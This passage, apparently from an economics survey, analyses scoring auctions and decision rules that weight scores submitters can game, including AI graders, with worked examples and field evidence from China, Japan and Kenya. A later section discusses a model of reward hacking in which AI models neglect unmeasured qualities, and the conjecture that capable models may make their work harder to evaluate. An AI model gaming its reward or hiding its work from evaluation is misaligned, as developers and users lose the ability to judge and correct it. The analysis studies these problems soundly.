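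With the same costs as before, the efficient firm can offer a score of up to α²/2, and the favourite can offer up to α²/4 + αm. The efficient firm therefore wins if α ≥ 4m. When m is 0.3, the favourite wins at full weight (α = 1). It delivers a quality of 0.5 at a price of 0.30, which leaves the buyer a gain of 0.20. Raising the weight to 1.2 lets the efficient firm win and deliver a quality of 1.2 for 0.72. That is more quality than the buyer would ideally want, but the buyer's gain rises to 0.48 because it no longer pays for quality that doesn't exist. When m is only 0.1, the efficient firm wins easily and the best weight is 0.73.

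In this example the buyer even benefits from the corruption. With an honest official and the best weight, the buyer would gain only 0.33, because the efficient firm would face a weaker rival and could charge more.

The result reverses because Burguet and Che let either firm buy the inflation, whereas Huang and Xia give it to the weaker firm for free. The favourite's advantage then grows in proportion to the weight, while the efficient firm's real advantage grows with the square of the weight, so a high enough weight always puts the efficient firm ahead. If the official favours the efficient firm instead, a higher weight only increases what the buyer overpays. Huang and Xia's result holds only if the efficient firm is less likely than its rival to be the favourite, and they note that large, efficient firms often have the best connections.

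The two buyers also have different tools. Burguet and Che's buyer can give a bonus specifically to the efficient firm, so it doesn't have to rely on the weight to determine who wins. Huang and Xia's buyer has to use the same rule for both firms because it doesn't know which is which.

Such a buyer could instead set a minimum quality and take the lowest price. In the example, a minimum of 1.02 gives the buyer 0.50, slightly more than the best weight does. The favourite can no longer win with the cheap, low quality that suits it best, so the buyer can exclude it without demanding as much quality from the efficient firm. The buyer still needs to know both firms' costs and the size of m to choose the right minimum or weight, and few buyers do.

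### How gaming differs from bribery

A bribed official and a gamed AI grader both inflate a bid's measured quality, and lowering the weight on quality makes the inflation less valuable. The amount of inflation is often limited, too. Burguet and Che point out that an official couldn't rate a conventional train above the newest high-speed models, but could tilt a close choice between two high-speed models. Similarly, rewriting a weak proposal can probably raise its AI grade only so far.

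A bribe is a transfer, so the official gains what the firm pays, whereas optimizing a text against an AI grader uses up effort and computing time without paying anyone. In Burguet and Che's model, only one of the rivals bidding for the official's favour gets it, but an AI grader can overrate every bidder at once. Bidders usually optimize before they know who has won, while only the winner pays a bribe. Burguet and Che note that if firms had to pay bribes up front, that alone would sometimes make the wrong firm win.

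In the bribery model, the wrong firm can win even though both firms pay the same price for influence. With an AI grader, the main danger is that some bidders are better at gaming it than others. If all bidders inflated their scores by the same amount, the better bid would still score higher.

Huang and Xia's fixed favourite corresponds to a bidder whose usual style the grader scores more highly. That bidder gets extra points without trying, and the number of points doesn't depend on how heavily the buyer weights the score. When bidders have to work to inflate their scores, they inflate them more if the score carries more weight.

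### An illustration with costly gaming

This example is an illustration, not a published result. A bidder has a fixed true quality η and can add m points of gaming at a cost of m²/(2k), where k is now its gaming ability. The buyer scores a bid as α(η + m) − p. As in Che's model, only the winner bears the costs.

One more point of gaming is worth α to the bidder and costs m/k, so the bidder stops at m = αk. This brings in α²k and costs α²k/2. The bidder's pseudotype is therefore

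αη + α²k/2.

Bidder A has a quality of 10 and a gaming ability of 1. Bidder B has a quality of 8 and a gaming ability of 6.

| Weight α | A's pseudotype | B's pseudotype | Winner | Price in a second-score auction | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 11 | B | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.125 | 4.75 | A | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The worse bidder wins at full weight, and most of its price covers the cost of its gaming. The two bidders tie at α = 0.8, and the better one wins at half weight. The second-score auction is still truthful, but the pseudotype each bidder reveals now combines quality with gaming ability, and the buyer sees only their sum.

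The weight can also be too low. If A's better work costs 0.3 more to supply, A wins only when α is between 0.2 and 0.6. B wins above that range because of its gaming and below it because of its lower cost.

Now let quality come from effort instead of being fixed. Effort q produces work worth 2√q to the buyer and costs the bidder θq. The bidder chooses √q = α/θ, which earns it α²/θ before any gaming. Its pseudotype becomes

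α²/θ + α²k/2 = α²(1/θ + k/2).

The weight now multiplies the whole expression, so changing the weight can't change the ranking. A bidder with θ = 1 and k = 1 has a pseudotype of 1.5α², while a less efficient rival with θ = 1.25 and k = 2 has one of 1.8α², so the rival wins at every weight. Halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 leaves the rival as the winner, but halves the real value of its work from 1.6 to 0.8 and its gaming from 2 to 1. In a second-score auction, the buyer's result still improves from a loss of 0.50 to a gain of 0.28, because it pays for less gaming.

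Whether a lower weight helps the better bidder thus depends on how quickly real quality and inflation each respond to the weight. Huang and Xia's model is consistent with this.

| Source of quality | Source of inflation | Weight that favours the better bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Costly gaming | Lower |
| Effort | Costly gaming | Makes no difference |
| Effort | Free points for the weaker bidder | Higher |

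An author with a finished paper and a week until the deadline is close to the first case, because there is little time to do anything but rewrite. A company deciding how to spend a year's training budget is closer to the second. The exact tie in the second case comes from the chosen cost functions. A lower weight again favours the better bidder if gaming responds more strongly to the weight than real effort does, and hurts that bidder if real effort responds more strongly.

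Bidders who must pay for gaming before the auction will game less when they expect to lose. By the reasoning in the previous section, a bidder with a chance W of winning games up to m = αkW. Most gaming therefore comes from bidders who already have a good chance of winning, whether or not their work is good.

### Criteria written for one bidder in China

Field evidence suggests that officials can rig a scoring auction through its criteria without swaying the evaluators. In *Rigging the Scores*, Chen (2024) collected records of more than 300,000 public purchases in one Chinese province between 2006 and January 2021. In the province's open scoring auctions, at least five randomly chosen experts grade the bids against published criteria. Random selection makes the experts hard to bribe, so officials instead write criteria that only one firm can meet, and other firms submit token bids to reach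 the legal minimum of three bidders. About 61% of the auctions had exactly three bidders.

One auction for organic fertilizer shows the pattern. The three bidders had price scores of 29.9, 30 and 29.5 out of 30, but quality scores of 68.4, 21.2 and 17.2 out of 70. The winner had promised a kickback of 5%, and a court later sentenced the official in charge to seven years in prison.

Chen built a statistical test for such cases from the theory of pseudotypes. In a competitive auction, a winner has no reason to offer a much higher score than its strongest rival could match, since it could have charged more instead. Chen used the distribution of scores to estimate how much profit each bidder kept, and from that its pseudotype. The test flagged an auction if the losers' pseudotypes were far below the level expected from the winning score. It flagged about 65% of auctions overall, 70% of those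 with three bidders and 48% of those with five. A stricter version flagged 57% overall.

To check the test, Chen gave the tender documents for 500 randomly chosen purchases to five procurement experts, who didn't know the bidders or the results. The experts found suspicious criteria in 91% of the cases that the test had flagged (317 of 349), which is less impressive given that they found such criteria in 75% of all cases. The test's flagging rates are more informative. It flagged 85% of the cases that the experts found suspicious and 26% of the rest.

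A cartel of bidders could also produce large gaps between winners and losers. Chen considers this less likely, because about 86% of the pairs of firms that met in an auction met only once or twice, and cartels usually need more regular contact.

Chen also estimated the firms' costs and simulated two reforms. The first raises the weight on price by 10 percentage points, which lowers the weight on quality.

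| Simulated reform | Auctions | Price | Quality | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points more weight on price | Flagged | −8.2% | −1.5% | +0.9% |
| 10 points more weight on price | Not flagged | −2.9% | −6.5% | −3.9% |
| Experts remove needless criteria | Flagged | −14.5% | +3.9% | +9.6% |

The changes in quality and overall score in the first row are too small to distinguish from zero. Across all auctions, putting more weight on price made almost no difference to the overall score, because losses in the honest auctions offset any gains in the rigged ones. Having anonymous experts review the criteria before the auction produced a much larger gain. About 70% of that gain came from making the chosen winner compete, and the rest came from two extra bidders who were assumed to join.

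These results don't directly test Burguet and Che's advice, because the officials in Chen's study rig the criteria, not the grading. They show that accurate grading protects a buyer only if the criteria are sound. A perfect AI grader would have given the fertilizer firm the same 68.4 points. The simulations also show the downside of giving quality less weight in every auction when only some are rigged.

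### Subjective scores and cartels in Japan

Random error looks harmful in Sano and Tsuruoka's model because their bidders compete, but the same error can help the buyer if bidders collude. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, studied construction contracts from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation. Until 2005, the ministry almost always chose the lowest price. It then moved gradually to scoring auctions, in which a committee of engineers gives each proposal points and the highest ratio of points to price wins. A proposal that just meets the requirements gets 100 points. The maximum later rose from 110 to 170.

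Prices went down under scoring auctions. If the bidders had been competing, prices should have gone up, because firms would have offered better and more expensive work to earn points. The average winning bid was 94.7% of the ministry's reserve price, the most it would pay, in 83,116 price-only auctions, and 89.5% in 11,618 scoring auctions. For contracts above 200 million yen, it fell from 96% to 88%.

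The ministry also opened its auctions to more firms at about the same time, which could have lowered prices by itself. But in six of the nine regions, almost all large contracts were already open before the ministry introduced scoring, and their prices still fell when it did. Ortner and colleagues also followed 758 contracts that came up every year, such as the upkeep of a flowerbed at a dam. Between 2005 and 2006, the share of these awarded by scoring rose from under 1% to 45%, and their average winning bid fell from 95.6% to 92.7% of the reserve price. The reserve price barely changed, so the drop came from lower bids.

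Ortner and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of policing a cartel. Members agree on who should win and at what price, and in a price-only auction the published bids expose anyone who cheats. In a scoring auction, a member can stick to the agreed price and secretly submit a better proposal. The ministry published the points but not the proposals, so the others couldn't tell whether a surprise winner had cheated or had just impressed the engineers. Winning bids also fell in the price-only auctions that the ministry continued to hold after 2005. This fits the explanation, because members who expect the cartel to earn less in future have less reason to keep to its agreements now.

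The prices alone don't show whether the ministry got better work, and the benefit depends on there being a cartel to disrupt. Ortner and colleagues also warn that explicit scoring formulas and published proposals could make collusion easier. A predictable AI grader could do the same. If it gave the same proposal the same score every time and bidders could run it themselves, a cartel could assign each member a score in advance and use the published results to spot anyone who deviated.

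## How much weight to give a score that submitters can inflate

In an auction, putting less weight on quality saves the buyer money but can also change who wins. Many designers have no price to consider. For example, a funder who sizes grants by an AI score may only want each grant to match the quality of the project. Frankel and Kartik's advice to rely less on a score that submitters can game comes from a model of such a designer.

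### The simplest case

Each submitter has a true quality η and a gaming ability γ. The designer sees only the score x and makes a decision βx, such as the size of a grant, so β is the weight on the score. With the same gaming costs as in the auction example, a submitter adds βγ points, so the score is

x = η + βγ.

Suppose that quality and gaming ability are unrelated, and that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (Setting the means to 0 is harmless, because the designer can subtract the average inflation from every score.) The decision then differs from true quality by (β − 1)η + β²γ, and the expected squared error is

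(β − 1)² + β⁴.

The (β − 1)² term is the error from treating good and bad submissions too much alike. The β⁴ term comes from gaming, and it grows quickly because a higher weight makes submitters game more and makes each inflated point count for more.

Ignoring the score (β = 0) gives an error of 1. Taking it at face value (β = 1) also gives an error of 1, because half of the variation in scores now comes from gaming. The designer can then collect new data and estimate how much quality rises with each point of score. This estimate is 1/(1 + β²), which is 0.5 when β is 1. But once the designer uses a weight of 0.5, submitters game less, so the next estimate is 0.8, and the one after that is 0.61. The estimates settle at 0.682, where the estimate equals the weight in use. The error at this weight is 0.318.

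A lower weight does better still. The error is smallest where 2(β − 1) + 4β³ = 0, which gives a weight of 0.590 and an error of 0.289. Suppose the designer lowers the weight from 0.682 to 0.672. If the scores stayed the same, this would add only 0.0004 to the error, because 0.682 was the best weight for those scores and small changes from the best weight barely affect the error. But submitters also game less, which makes the scores more informative and reduces the error by 0.0064.

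### What commitment is worth

At a weight of 0.590, submitters game so little that a weight of 0.742 would be justified. If the designer switched to 0.742 after the submissions arrived, the error would fall from 0.289 to 0.258. But submitters who expect the switch will game more, and the weight ends up back at 0.682, with an error of 0.318. A designer who cannot commit to 0.590 therefore gets an error about 10% higher than one who can.

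The table shows how the result changes with the spread of gaming. The first column compares the standard deviation of the points that gaming adds when the score has full weight with the standard deviation of quality.

| Spread of gaming | Error at face value | Self-consistent weight (error) | Committed weight (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of quality | 0.25 | 0.85 (0.152) | 0.77 (0.141) |
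| Equal | 1 | 0.68 (0.318) | 0.59 (0.289) |
| Twice that of quality | 4 | 0.50 (0.500) | 0.42 (0.461) |

If V is the variance of gaming ability, the self-consistent weight solves β + Vβ³ = 1 and the committed weight solves β + 2Vβ³ = 1. A designer can therefore find the committed weight by doubling V in the first equation. The committed weight is more than 79% of the self-consistent one for any V. Most of the improvement over taking scores at face value thus comes from allowing for gaming at all, and commitment adds a smaller gain.

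Commitment can matter far more when weaker submitters are better at gaming. Frankel and Kartik give the example of online sellers who cut corners on their products and also pay for fake reviews. Gaming then narrows the gaps between scores, so a designer who keeps re-estimating the weight will raise it to widen them again, which encourages more gaming and narrows the gaps further. Suppose gaming ability has an almost perfect negative correlation with quality and a standard deviation just over a quarter as large. At a weight of 2, gaming halves every gap and the weight restores it, so a designer who commits to about 2 makes almost perfect decisions. Without commitment, the weight rises toward 4, where gaming cancels nearly all the differences in quality and the designer does hardly better than by ignoring the score.

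### When the advice changes

Frankel and Kartik assume that the designer cares only about quality, but in some settings gaming ability is valuable too, as when a student who prepares well for tests is also likely to do well in later courses. Their earlier paper, *Muddled Information* (2019), showed that higher stakes can make behaviour less informative about one trait and more informative about another. In the simplest case above, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to measure, the designer should commit to a higher weight than the self-consistent one. A designer who wants to encourage effort may also prefer a higher weight, while one who wants to limit the effort submitters waste on gaming should choose a lower one.

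The advice also assumes that submitters differ in gaming ability, since a designer can subtract inflation that is the same for everyone. Scales with a maximum, such as 1 to 10, are an exception, and many AI graders use them. Inflated scores pile up at the top of these scales even when everyone is equally good at gaming. Frankel and Kartik find in a simple model that a lower weight helps in this case too.

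The analysis covers only linear rules, in which each extra point of score changes the decision by the same amount. This may not be a serious restriction, because *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* proves that a designer who wants the best guaranteed result can always replace a non-linear rule with a linear one that does at least as well.

In many contests, the AI score alone decides who wins, so lowering its weight has no effect. If a conference accepts the top fifth of papers by AI score, multiplying every score by 0.59 changes neither the ranking nor the reward for gaming. To reduce the AI score's influence, the conference has to add other evidence, such as human reviews.

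### Several measures in one score

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) extends the problem to several measures that submitters can distort, some harder to distort than others. An intermediary sees all the measures and can commit to a formula that combines them into a single score. A decision-maker sees only the score and can't commit in advance to how it will use it, so it makes whatever decision looks best once it has the score.

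To see how this helps, suppose a funder has an AI rating of each proposal, which applicants can game as in the simplest case, and a pilot study result, which they cannot. The pilot measures quality with a random error of variance 1, a number made up for illustration.

| Arrangement | Weight on AI rating | Weight on pilot | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder sees both measures | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
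| Funder sees only a combined score | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
| Funder sees both and can commit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

With the combined score, applicants game the rating less because it counts for less. If the funder could see the two measures separately, it would now put 0.65 on the rating and 0.18 on the pilot, but it sees only the total. It also has no reason to adjust the total, because the extra weight on the pilot makes the score right on average, so applicants with a score of 1 have an average quality of 1.

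Ball proves that the best score generally gives some measures too little weight, to discourage distortion, and others too much, to keep the score correct on average. The decision-maker prefers such a score to seeing all the measures, because hiding them partly makes up for its inability to commit in advance to how it will use them. An AI grader that rates papers separately for clarity, novelty and evidence could likewise pass only a weighted total to the committee.

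Combining measures reduces the loss of information but doesn't eliminate it. Ball also shows that, when the decision-maker sees every measure, no equilibrium is fully informative if submitters differ in their ability to distort each measure and none of these abilities can be worked out from the others.

### Rules that expect inflated scores

Frankel and Kartik's best rule still leaves some gaming, since only a weight of zero would stop it. In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) explain why a designer may even ask for inflated scores. In their model, each submitter has a natural score, which it can submit for free, and must spend resources to submit any other. By a standard theorem, the revelation principle, the designer needs to consider only rules under which submitters report their private information honestly. These reports are separate from the submitted scores, so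 under the best rule the designer may ask a submitter who truthfully reports a natural score of 6 to submit an 8.

A designer can set a pass mark that allows for inflation. Suppose the designer wants to accept everyone with a quality of at least 6. Passing is worth 1 to a submitter and each point of inflation takes away 0.5, so nobody inflates by more than 2 points. A pass mark of 8 then accepts exactly the right people, because those with a quality between 6 and 8 inflate their scores to 8 and those below 6 don't try.

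A truthful rule, which removes every reason to inflate, can raise the chance of acceptance by at most 0.5 per point. The most accurate such rule raises it steadily from 0 at a score of 5 to 1 at a score of 7. Everyone in between is accepted or rejected by chance, and if they are evenly spread, a quarter of them get the wrong decision. However, the truthful rule saves the effort submitters would put into inflation. Under the pass mark of 8, those with a quality between 6 and 8 put in effort worth, on average, half the value of passing.

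Perez-Richet and Skreta call inflation that improves decisions "productive falsification". It works in the example because good submitters need less inflation to reach the bar than bad ones do. Differences in gaming ability weaken this advantage. If each point of inflation takes some submitters only 0.25 units of effort, they can reach 8 from a quality of 4. A truthful rule also becomes less effective, because the chance of acceptance must now rise more slowly, over scores from 4 to 8, to keep these submitters honest. A designer should tolerate inflation when the effort needed to reach the bar depends mostly on true quality and accurate decisions matter more than submitters' wasted effort.

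In several of the cases that Perez-Richet and Skreta solve, the best rule depends only on the submitted score. The evaluator also doesn't have to commit to a decision in advance. In the example, accepting everyone who submits an 8 is still the right decision once the scores are in, because all of them have a quality of at least 6.

### A field experiment in Kenya

These rules all require an estimate of how much submitters will game the score. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) estimated this in Nairobi and tested a rule based on the results. Many Kenyans take small loans from apps that score applicants on their phone use. The researchers built a similar app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, and 1,557 people joined the study. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to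 its prediction of a personal trait, such as income or intelligence.

To estimate how hard each behaviour was to game, the researchers compared two types of week. In control weeks, the app paid everyone the same whatever they did, which showed their normal phone use. In other weeks, it offered each person a randomly chosen rate for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. They modelled behaviour as changing in proportion to the rate offered, and by more for people with greater gaming ability. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced could change their behaviour about 9% more easily than the others. When the estimate also included differences that the survey didn't capture, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as those at the 10th.

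The researchers then trained two rules to predict each trait. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard form of regression that drops weak predictors. For the adjusted rule, they minimized the error expected after people responded to it, as Frankel and Kartik's committed designer does. Both rules used at most three behaviours so that people could read them on a small screen. The table shows the rules for guessing income.

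| Behaviour | Estimated weekly increase if each pays 1 cent | Ordinary rule (cents each) | Adjusted rule (cents each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing texts | 29 | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Incoming texts | 27 | +0.07 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 18 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Outgoing calls | 2 | +0.63 | +0.54 |

The adjusted rule gives much less weight to outgoing texts, which are easy to change, and only slightly less to calls. It also replaces incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

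In the last weeks of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers told some participants only which trait the app was guessing, and showed others the exact formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour. The next table gives the typical error in payments (the root mean squared error) across all traits.

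| Condition | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal phone use, no reward | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the formula was disclosed, the adjusted rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, while disclosing the formula and switching to the adjusted rule raised the error by only 9.3%. For income alone, the adjusted rule also did better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

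The results also support the claim that a score becomes less informative because some submitters inflate it more than others. When Björkegren and colleagues removed unexplained differences in gaming ability from their model, it predicted the errors of disclosed rules no better than a model that assumed no gaming. Much of the adjusted rule's benefit came from allowing for those differences.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The model predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed adjusted rule, close to the actual figure, but $7.78 for the ordinary rule, far above the actual $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues (2026) note in an online appendix that they chose traits partly because the two rules differed enough to compare, so the gain on a typical trait could be smaller. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, which makes the typical error just 1.5%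 smaller than if the app had guessed the average for everyone.

Designers can also retrain an ordinary rule each time people adapt to it. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, the retrained rule came close to the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse. In another simulation, which Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how badly gaming can hurt, the retrained rule never settled and kept alternating between high and low weights on the most easily gamed behaviour. Its squared error was still above 1,000 after 1,000 rounds, compared with about 7 for the adjusted rule.

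### Estimating gaming costs for an AI grader

A conference could run a similar experiment by telling randomly chosen authors that the AI score will make up 0%, 20% or 40% of the decision on their papers. Comparing the groups' scores would show how strongly authors respond to the weight. Most authors would take part only once, but that may be enough. Björkegren and colleagues repeated their analysis using one randomly chosen rewarded week per person. Averaged over many such samples, the estimates had a correlation of 0.9987 with the original ones, though any single sample would be noisier. If the conference already uses an AI score, it has no submissions written without one in mind to compare with, so the estimates depend more on the model being right.

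The researchers in Kenya could treat every response as gaming because sending more texts doesn't make anyone richer. But the conference couldn't measure gaming from higher scores alone, because an author who rewrites a paper for an AI grader may also make it clearer or fix a mistake. The conference would need to have experts judge the original and revised versions without knowing which was which, then count as gaming only the part of the score increase that their judgments don't support.

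Listing what submitters might change is also harder. Each Kenyan rule used at most three behaviours with known weights, whereas a language model responds to the whole text in ways that nobody has written down. One solution is to treat the AI score as a single measure and estimate only how much the gains from gaming vary between submitters. If the standard deviation of those gains at full weight were half that of true quality, Frankel and Kartik's formula would give a committed weight of 0.77. This approach still misses tricks that submitters haven't discovered yet. To deal with that problem in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, held focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behaviour and discussed these with participants when they joined. They compare this to hiring friendly hackers to look for security holes.

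These costs can be estimated more cheaply, but less reliably, by asking people to predict behavior. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. Their predictions correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in simulations with the formula disclosed, a rule based on the predictions achieved about four fifths of the adjusted rule's advantage when predicting income, though it made almost no difference when predicting intelligence.

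A designer could also use language models to estimate how much human submitters would game a score. In *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), models including GPT-4.1 advised people on how to allocate effort to raise their score from a simple classifier. In most settings, the advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical best response, although the models didn't know the exact scoring formula. They sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth, so a designer who relied on them could overestimate gaming. When the submitters are AI models, the designer can measure gaming directly by training copies with different weights on the score.

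Any estimate will go out of date as new tools make gaming easier. If only some submitters use them, gaming ability becomes more unequal and the best weight falls. A rough estimate can still be much better than none. In a simulation in their 2020 paper, Björkegren and colleagues assumed gaming costs twice the true values and ignored how changing one behaviour affects another. The adjusted rule's squared error rose from 1.9 to 10.8, compared with 3,961 for a rule that made no allowance for gaming.

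## Unmeasured qualities and secret or random tests

The rules in the previous section correct for inflation in a score that reflects true quality. Many graders also fail to measure some qualities at all. An AI grader that reads a paper can judge whether the argument is clear, but it usually can't check whether the experiments took place as described. Submitters may neglect these unmeasured qualities even if they never inflate their scores. A designer can respond by measuring more qualities or by hiding which ones count.

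### Effort follows measurement

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who divides effort between several tasks. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) summarises their main result: when effort on one task makes effort on another harder, a higher reward for the first typically raises effort on it and lowers effort on the second.

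If an hour of work is equally hard on either task, the worker spends every hour on the one that pays more, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's student does. The designer therefore gets work on both tasks only by paying the same rate for each. The designer can't pay for a task it can't measure, so any reward for the other task draws all the effort away from it. The designer may have to weaken the rewards for everything, including the tasks it can measure well, and rely on whatever care the worker takes unpaid. A company that rewards a coding model for passing tests has the same problem if it also wants readable code.

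### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this result to AI models. They assume that a piece of work has N separate qualities, of which the evaluation measures only K. The AI model responds to the evaluation by dividing a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, among the qualities. More effort always improves a quality, but with diminishing returns.

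Quality i has a true weight wᵢ for the designer, and the evaluation rewards it with weight rᵢ if it measures it at all. The AI model behaves as though it had partly adopted the designer's goals. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its behaviour that the evaluation drives instead. It therefore divides its effort as if the weights were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality, and
(1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

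Dividing this weight by the true weight wᵢ gives Wang and Huang's distortion index, Dᵢ. It equals 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and is higher for every measured one.

The proof compares the AI model's division of effort with the one the designer would choose, assuming both put some effort into every quality. In each division, the last unit of effort must be worth the same on every quality, since otherwise moving some effort between qualities would improve the result. This common value is the budget multiplier, written μ* for the AI model and μ for the designer. The AI model puts more than the ideal effort into quality i exactly when Dᵢ is greater than μ*/μ. Suppose an unmeasured quality got at least its ideal effort. Every measured quality has a higher D, so all of them would get more than their ideal effort, and the total would exceed the budget. Every unmeasured quality therefore gets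 less than its ideal effort.

In this model, all effort improves something the designer values, so reward hacking means neglecting the unmeasured qualities. This differs from the gaming in earlier sections, which added nothing to true quality.

### Testing the distortion index

Wang and Huang suggest calculating D before releasing a model to predict which measured qualities will get too much effort (D above 1) and which will get too little (D below 1). The designer would ask experts for the true weights and derive the evaluation's weights from the reward model, the AI grader used in training.

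The rule is wrong because the dividing line is μ*/μ, which is generally not 1. In the table, all qualities have a true weight of 1, effort e produces quality √e, and λ is 0.5.

| Weights in the evaluation | D for each quality | Dividing line | Share of effort | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unmeasured | 1, 0.5 | 0.79 | 80%, 20% | 50% each |
| 0.5, unmeasured | 0.75, 0.5 | 0.64 | 69%, 31% | 50% each |
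| 4, 1.2, unmeasured | 2.5, 1.1, 0.5 | 1.60 | 81%, 16%, 3% | 33% each |

In the first row, the evaluation rewards the measured quality at its true weight, so the rule predicts no distortion, but that quality gets 80% of the effort. In the second row, the rule predicts too little effort on the measured quality, but it gets too much. In the third row, the second quality has a D of 1.1, so the rule predicts too much effort on it, but it gets less than half its ideal share.

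The main theorem still holds after the correction. The quality with the highest D always gets too much effort, and those with the lowest D always get too little. For qualities in between, the designer has to calculate the dividing line between too much and too little, which depends on all the weights and on how effort turns into quality. Wang and Huang's further claim that a higher D means more effort holds only if the true weights are equal. For example, an unmeasured quality that matters four times as much as a measured one can still get 80% of the effort, although its ideal share is 94%.

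Some distortion is inevitable in this model, but it may be small. In the first row, the total value of the work is only 5% below the ideal, though the loss rises to 23% if λ is 0.9. The calculation also requires the designer to list the unmeasured qualities, which are the ones a designer is most likely to overlook. Wang and Huang ran no experiments, so nobody has tested the corrected index on a real AI model.

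### More tools, less coverage

Wang and Huang also claim that evaluation falls behind as AI models get more tools, such as web browsers and databases. Each tool adds at least one quality, namely whether the model used it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the model passed the right search results to the database. With T tools, and a share α of the pairs interacting, there are at least

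T + αT(T − 1)/2

qualities. Suppose a tenth of the pairs interact and the designer can measure two qualities per tool. With 10 tools, that covers everything. With 100 tools it covers 34% of the qualities, and with 1,000 tools it covers 4%.

Coverage approaches zero only if the number of measured qualities grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang consider this the normal case, because adding a tool takes little work but testing it with every existing tool takes a lot. The result also depends on α staying constant. If each new tool interacts with only a few others, the number of qualities grows in proportion to the number of tools, and coverage need not fall.

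One possible solution is to rate the final result as a whole instead of each step. Wang and Huang reply that a single rating measures only one dimension, but in their formula the AI model responds to a weighted sum of qualities, which is also a single number. An overall rating that gave every quality its true weight would produce the ideal division of effort. However, some qualities don't show in the result. A traveller may be happy with a booking and never learn that the AI agent sent a passport number to the wrong company.

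The further claim that reward hacking grows without bound as coverage falls doesn't follow from the proof. The table shows how much value is lost under the same assumptions as before, with λ = 0.5. In the middle column, the evaluation gives each measured quality its true weight. In the last column, the evaluation's total weight stays the same however few qualities it measures.

| Share of qualities measured | Loss, true weight for each | Loss, constant total weight |
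|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

In the middle column, an evaluation that covers almost nothing has almost no influence, so the AI model goes back to following the designer's goals. The last column is probably closer to real training, since developers don't weaken the reward just because it covers less. Wang and Huang's conclusion may therefore be right, but it needs the extra assumption that the reward stays equally strong as coverage falls. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable models will start making their work harder to evaluate.

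### When AI makes routine work cheap

AI can also change which human submitters do well. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which entrants divide their effort between creative and mechanical work. The organizer wants creative work but sees only the total score from both. Creative work is more productive for abler entrants, while mechanical work, such as trying thousands of settings for a program, raises the score equally for everyone. AI makes mechanical work more productive.

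Suppose an hour of creative work adds 5 points for a strong entrant and 2 for a weak one, and each entrant uses whichever kind of work is faster. The table shows how long each needs to score 30 points. It leaves out the diminishing returns in the actual model.

| Points per hour of mechanical work | Strong entrant | Weak entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | 15 hours |
| 3 | 6 hours | 10 hours |
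| 6 | 5 hours | 5 hours |

In the first two rows, a high score takes the strong entrant less time, so strong entrants aim higher and the score is informative. In the last row, both entrants use only mechanical work and need the same time for any given score, so they aim for the same score and it no longer shows who is more able. Qiu and colleagues prove that the score separates all entrants when AI is weak enough and none of them when it is strong enough. When AI strength is between these levels, strong entrants still stand out but weak ones look alike.

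The collapse depends on AI making every extra hour of mechanical work more productive without limit. AI might instead finish the routine part in minutes, after which more mechanical work would add little. Strong entrants would then have a reason to return to creative work, and the scores would separate again.

Qiu and colleagues recommend steeper prizes and contests that require more creative work. Frankel and Kartik recommend lower stakes, but submitters in their model can't change their true quality. In Qiu and colleagues' model, steeper prizes push entrants to aim higher, and more of them add creative work because mechanical work has diminishing returns. Fewer entrants then rely on mechanical work alone, although total mechanical work can still rise. Steeper prizes don't help if AI is so strong that mechanical work remains the better choice for everyone.

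The evidence comes from 28 machine-learning competitions held on the website Kaggle between 2010 and 2021. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to count creative and mechanical techniques in about 1,500 public programs from entrants. Expert programmers used roughly 50% more creative techniques than other entrants but about the same number of mechanical ones, and they scored about 4% higher. This fits the prediction for weak AI. The competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they can't test the predicted collapse. The sample is also selective, since only about 3% of entries had public code and Kaggle awards expert status for popular public code.

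### Hiding the test

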